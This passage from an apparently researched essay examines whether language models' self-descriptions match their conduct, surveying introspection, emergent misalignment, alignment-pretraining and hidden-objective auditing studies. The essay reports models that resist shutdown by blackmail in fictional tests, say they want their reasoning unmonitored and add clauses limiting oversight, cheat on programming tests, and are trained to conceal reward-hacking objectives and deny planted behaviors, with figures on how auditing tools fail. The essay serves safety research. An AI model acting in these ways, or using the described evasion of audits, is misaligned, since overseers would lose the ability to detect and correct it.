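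A report reached in this way meets Comșa and Shanahan's criterion. But if the model tries the cases in writing, the report fails Song and colleagues' criterion, because a researcher could give the model the same cases using the same amount of computation. The researcher might not mind, as long as the answer is true. *Introspection in LLMs*, a forum discussion, considers whether introspection has to happen within one forward pass, since a model that has begun to write can infer its states from its own words. The reply is that thinking can extend over many tokens, and that the difficulty of distinguishing introspection from this kind of inference is a measurement problem.

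Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, gave an early reason to think that models could use something like this method. They reported that models trained to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations did so better than other models, even ones trained on records of that behavior. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could do this by simulating its own response. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claimed that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, though the ability doesn't transfer easily between models or tasks. But Blandfort and Pawar's models could have tried the exact test questions on themselves, and their predictions showed little sign that they had.

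None of the injection experiments tested reports about a weight. To test this, a researcher would have to change how much harm counts, keep the text the same, and see whether the model's description of its values changed to match. Adding a vector is a poor way to do this because it may only make acts look more harmful. Further training can change the weight itself, and the researcher can leave every description of the model's values out of the training data.

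## Training conduct and self-description separately

If a model's learned value and its description of that value are one state, training can't change one without changing the other. When a programmer edits the entry for harm in the toy judge's stored table, she changes both the verdicts and the printed sentence. In the original toy, she can change the weights without changing the sentence. Researchers can't look up which kind of system a language model is, but they can train it on only conduct or only descriptions, then measure both.

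If conduct and self-description both change, the states behind them may still be separate and share a cause. An actor cast as a miser will hoard his props and talk about loving money, because the script calls for both. If only one changes, the case for two states is stronger, though the training may only have taught the model not to report a state it still represents.

### From conduct to description

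Betley and colleagues, in "Tell me about yourself" (2025), fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behavior without naming it. In one task the examples were choices of a gamble over a smaller but guaranteed reward, and in another they contained code with security flaws. The models could then describe what they had learned to do. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives "The code I write is insecure" as an example of such a description.

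Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments on open models. They asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and had models rate their appetite for risk from 0 to 100. They counted 82 to 85 percent of the answers about code as self-aware, and all of the answers about risk. In a third task, they trained the model to make a user say a secret word. When they asked the model for that word, they counted 56 to 72 percent of its answers as self-aware, depending on the word and the training method.

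A very small change to the model was enough. In the smallest version, Bozoukov and colleagues changed one component in one layer, so that its output became

**h** = W**x** + α(**a** · **x**)**b**.

W is the component's original table of parameters, **x** is its input, and α is a fixed scale. Training adjusts only the vectors **a** and **b**. The change in the output always lies along **b**, and **a** determines its size. Bozoukov and colleagues replaced this update with a single steering vector, which they had trained to make the example behavior more likely. The vector produced self-aware answers 100 percent of the time for risk and 87 percent for code, although they had not trained it on descriptions.

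One state could produce both the conduct and the description without the model knowing anything about itself. A vector that makes risk more attractive would lead a model to choose gambles and also to answer "risk" when asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", because that question is nearly a choice between gambles. Similarly, a model steered toward bread can name bread without detecting anything about its own state. A generic-subject control, which asks the same question about AI systems in general, would help. If the fine-tuned model also said that AI systems in general write insecure code, its answer about itself would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

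It would also help to train several copies to different degrees. Suppose each copy prefers a 50 percent chance of a reward x to a guaranteed reward s whenever

0.5x > ks.

A copy with k = 1 chooses by average payoff, while one with k = 0.5 accepts gambles that pay much less on average than the sure reward. If the copies' ratings of their own appetite for risk rose as k fell, the ratings would carry information about each copy's standard, whereas the single word "risk" indicates only that the model favors risk.

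Bozoukov and colleagues found almost no overlap between the vectors for risk and for insecure code. Adding a vector from one task produced self-aware answers about the other only 10 to 22 percent of the time. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning activates a general ability to observe oneself. The researchers suggest the models may instead adopt separate personas for separate contexts.

### A change of persona

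The persona explanation is most plausible when the self-description goes far beyond the training examples. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. Either kind of data can make a model broadly harmful, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers then tried to reverse this effect by training the same models on correct answers or secure code.

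At each stage they measured how harmful the models' replies to 320 provocative prompts were. They also asked the models whether they were good or evil, harmless or harmful, and so on. The models answered some of these questions with a rating, and others by choosing which of two languages to use when replying to an unrelated question. The table gives averages over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

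| Training data | Measured harm, after bad data | Measured harm, after correction | Self-rated harm, after bad data | Self-rated harm, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, measured and self-rated harm had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues take this as evidence that models can recognize and report how harmful they are.

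A wrong answer about a capital city contains nothing about malice, though, so the models can't have copied "I am harmful" from the trivia. Perhaps the training pushed them toward a careless or malicious character of the kind a persona vector picks out. Text about such characters describes their actions and includes what they say about themselves, so the models could reproduce both without detecting anything about their own conduct. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that their models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without any introspective reasoning.

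On either explanation, the self-ratings are useful as long as they track conduct, but in the trivia models they did not always do so. After correction, the largest model's measured harm fell from 0.80 to 0.18. The two smaller models' measured harm stayed much higher, yet their self-rated harm dropped, so a developer who relied on their answers would have thought the correction had worked. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. The harm score uses the worst of ten replies to each prompt, so a model that gives one vicious reply in ten could score as harmful and still fairly call itself mostly harmless.

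### Training a model on its own record

Another approach is to measure what a model does and then train it to report the result. Binder and colleagues introduced a version of this in 2024, training models to predict their own responses to single prompts. Blandfort and Pawar applied it to tendencies. They fine-tuned four models on records of how readily the models agreed across many categories of question, then tested them on 40 categories left out of the training.

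Fine-tuning a model to describe its conduct can change that conduct. Let M₀ be the original model, and let G(M) be the model that results from training M₀ on a record of M's behavior. The first round gives M₁ = G(M₀), which has learned to describe M₀. If M₁ behaves differently from M₀, the description is out of date. Repeating the process helps only if it approaches a fixed point, a model M for which G(M) behaves as M does.

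| Model | Own predictions and own conduct, before training | New predictions and new conduct | New predictions and old conduct | Average shift in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

The middle three columns are correlations. Gemma's conduct hardly changed, so one round brought it close to a fixed point. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, whose conduct changed the most, partly describes the model it used to be. By their figures, this fits Qwen better, since Qwen's predictions match its old conduct more closely than its new conduct. Llama's predictions match its new conduct better, even though the training data recorded its old conduct. Perhaps learning to make the predictions shifted Llama's conduct toward them.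 That would be a case of self-description shaping conduct, but the figures alone can't confirm it.

The training taught the models a little about themselves. On the test of how models treat demographic groups, all four models' self-reports improved. For every model except DeepSeek, predictions based on other models' conduct improved too, because fine-tuning had made the model more typical. Subtracting the change in those predictions left each model with a gain in correlation of 0.07 to 0.29. The models showed no consistent gain on sycophancy or exam accuracy.

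Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' method with 30,000 hypothetical prompts. Llama's accuracy at predicting its response to a single prompt rose from 46 to 74 percent, but the correlation between its self-reports and its general tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Predicting single responses evidently wasn't enough for it to describe how it usually behaves. To learn its standard from such predictions, it would have to compare many of them, as the toy judge did with imaginary acts.

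### From description to conduct

Training a model on descriptions of a behavior can produce that behavior. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) wrote 40,000 documents for each of 14 behaviors, about made-up evaluations of a fictitious model called PRISM-4. The evaluators in these documents observe, for example, that PRISM-4 always flatters users or subtly favors Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the documents and told it in the system prompt that it was PRISM-4, without naming the behavior. The model then behaved as the documents described, although the fine-tuning data included no conversations demonstrating the behavior.

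The model learns from the documents what PRISM-4 does, and the system prompt then assigns it the role of PRISM-4. The resulting tendency can affect users, but the model may show it only when playing that role.

Most models are never trained on documents about a character with their own name, but all of them are trained on text about AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such text by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the training text, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave either well or badly. Each model then chose between two actions in scenarios about topics such as deception and avoiding shutdown.

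| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AI systems behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AI systems behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The last column matters most because the documents covered the other scenarios closely enough to reveal the preferred answer. Stories of good conduct helped even in scenarios that none of them covered. After further training as assistants, and with a prompt asking for helpful and harmless answers, the model trained on those stories chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. After the same further training, even the model trained on stories of bad conduct chose badly less often than the ordinary model.

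Blandfort and Pawar found that models' self-descriptions mostly reflect a shared picture of AI assistants. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that this picture also influences what models do, so a generic self-description could be partly true because the same training text shaped both the description and the behavior. But the documents in Tice and colleagues' study show AI systems acting, so they demonstrate behavior in the third person as well as describe it. The test also asked models to choose an action in writing, not to carry it out.

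In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) held the examples of conduct fixed and varied only the explanation. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents discussing a model specification, a developer's written account of how a model should behave. These documents include internal memos, research reports and blog posts, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. Li and colleagues found that two models with identical fine-tuning could acquire different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) adapts the same procedure, in which a language model divides a specification into topics and each topic into assertions about the model's character.

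That finding is the best evidence in these studies that a stated standard can help form an operative one. Suppose two models learn from the same conversations to tell buyers about a used car's faults. One has also read documents saying it does this because it hates deceit, and the other has read that it does so because buyers could get hurt. Both will tell a buyer about faulty brakes. But if a lie would protect someone, the first may refuse to tell it and the second may agree. The conversations alone don't determine which standard a model learns, just as all-or-nothing cases couldn't reveal whether the toy gave deceit any weight, but the documents could determine it.

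Anthropic trains its commercial models in a similar way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior the company intends Claude to have, and says that its content directly shapes Claude's behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits fictional dilemmas in which models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic reports that teaching the principles behind good conduct can work better than demonstrations alone, and that using both appears to work best.

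A constitution starts as a plan and becomes a true description only if training succeeds. When Claude acts honestly and says that it values honesty, the constitution may have caused both the value and the statement. The statement would then be true, but the value wouldn't have caused it, as with the toy factory's printed sentence.

Training on a self-description can also affect what a model says far more than what it does. In *Consciousness Cluster* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 short answers in which it claimed to be a conscious AI with feelings. They then tested 20 preferences that the answers never mentioned. James Chua, who worked on the study, warns that an answer such as "I feel angry when I am shut down" would have given the model a preference they wanted to test.

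The fine-tuned model sometimes expressed sadness about shutdown, and it said it wanted more autonomy and didn't want its reasoning monitored. When asked to contribute to a proposal for such monitoring, it sometimes added clauses to limit the monitoring. But it acted on these preferences only when explicitly invited to, and it kept helping with tasks it said conflicted with them. Telling an ordinary GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious shifted its stated preferences even more, so playing a role is enough to produce such statements. In Gibbard's terms, the model avows the norm, but there is little sign yet that the norm governs its conduct.

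### Models trained to hide what they do

Conduct and self-description separate most clearly when researchers train them to differ. In "Auditing language models for hidden objectives" (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its developers score its answers, and also trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams then examined the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it.

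Sheshadri and colleagues turned this game into a benchmark of 56 models. They trained a behavior into half of them with documents about PRISM-4 and into the other half with conversations demonstrating it. Many of the models readily confessed to the behavior when asked, including some that had seen only demonstrations, so the effect Betley and colleagues found also appears here.

The researchers then trained the models to stop confessing. They collected confessions, had another model rewrite them so that they revealed nothing, and trained each model on the results. They kept the two changes apart, so the final parameters were

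W′ = W + ΔW(behavior) + ΔW(denial).

The researchers left the first change alone while training the second, and included examples of the behavior to keep it strong. A stricter version of the training, which also penalized the original confessions, worked better. Confessions became much rarer, but all 56 models still showed their behavior more than the original Llama did. So a model's admissions about its conduct can change while the conduct remains, and a denial is no evidence that the behavior is absent.

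Sheshadri and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate each of the 56 models and make ten guesses about its hidden behavior. Claude Haiku 4.5 could use various tools as well as ordinary conversation.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Runs that identified the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
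| The investigator writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use a helper model to generate many varied prompts, and don't look inside the model being studied. Without those prompts, they did no better than conversation. Their success also depended on where the behavior came from. Having the model continue raw text succeeded in over 80 percent of runs on models trained with documents, presumably because these models can write more such documents. This recovers the description the model has read, whether or not it would describe itself that way.

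The investigator used the tool that makes a model write the user's message on models that praise the work of Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. The models generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then checked how the models treated people from other companies. With this tool, it found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The generated messages revealed the setting of the training conversations, and the investigator had to infer the tendency from that.

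Tools that read or change hidden states helped less. On models trained with documents and the milder denial training, they raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 percent. They made almost no difference on models trained with demonstrations, and slightly lowered the success rate against the stricter denial training. They did help expose one model's bias against AI regulation. Conversation alone exposed this bias in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into more interpretable features, raised that to 8. An activation oracle, a model trained to describe hidden states in words, raised it to 14.

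The failures again involve confusing a topic with a value. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but these weren't evidence of cheating, because any model that works on such problems has to represent their format. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and never looked for the cheating. When steered toward honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up these false leads. Confessions therefore need to be checked against conduct as much as denials do.

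Some behaviors were easy to find without special tools because they showed up in ordinary replies. Conversation alone exposed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. Behaviors were hardest to find in models that had learned them from demonstrations and then had the stricter denial training. The average success rate on those models was 22 percent, and no tool beat conversation by more than about 2 points.

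The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, often used its tools badly, so a better one might have found more. The researchers also planted each behavior with a small, separate round of training, which may leave clearer traces than a value acquired gradually. The models that were hardest to investigate still had their planted behaviors, but neither their answers nor the tools for reading hidden states reliably revealed them. These models may represent the behavior somewhere nobody looked, or they may be disposed to act that way without representing it.
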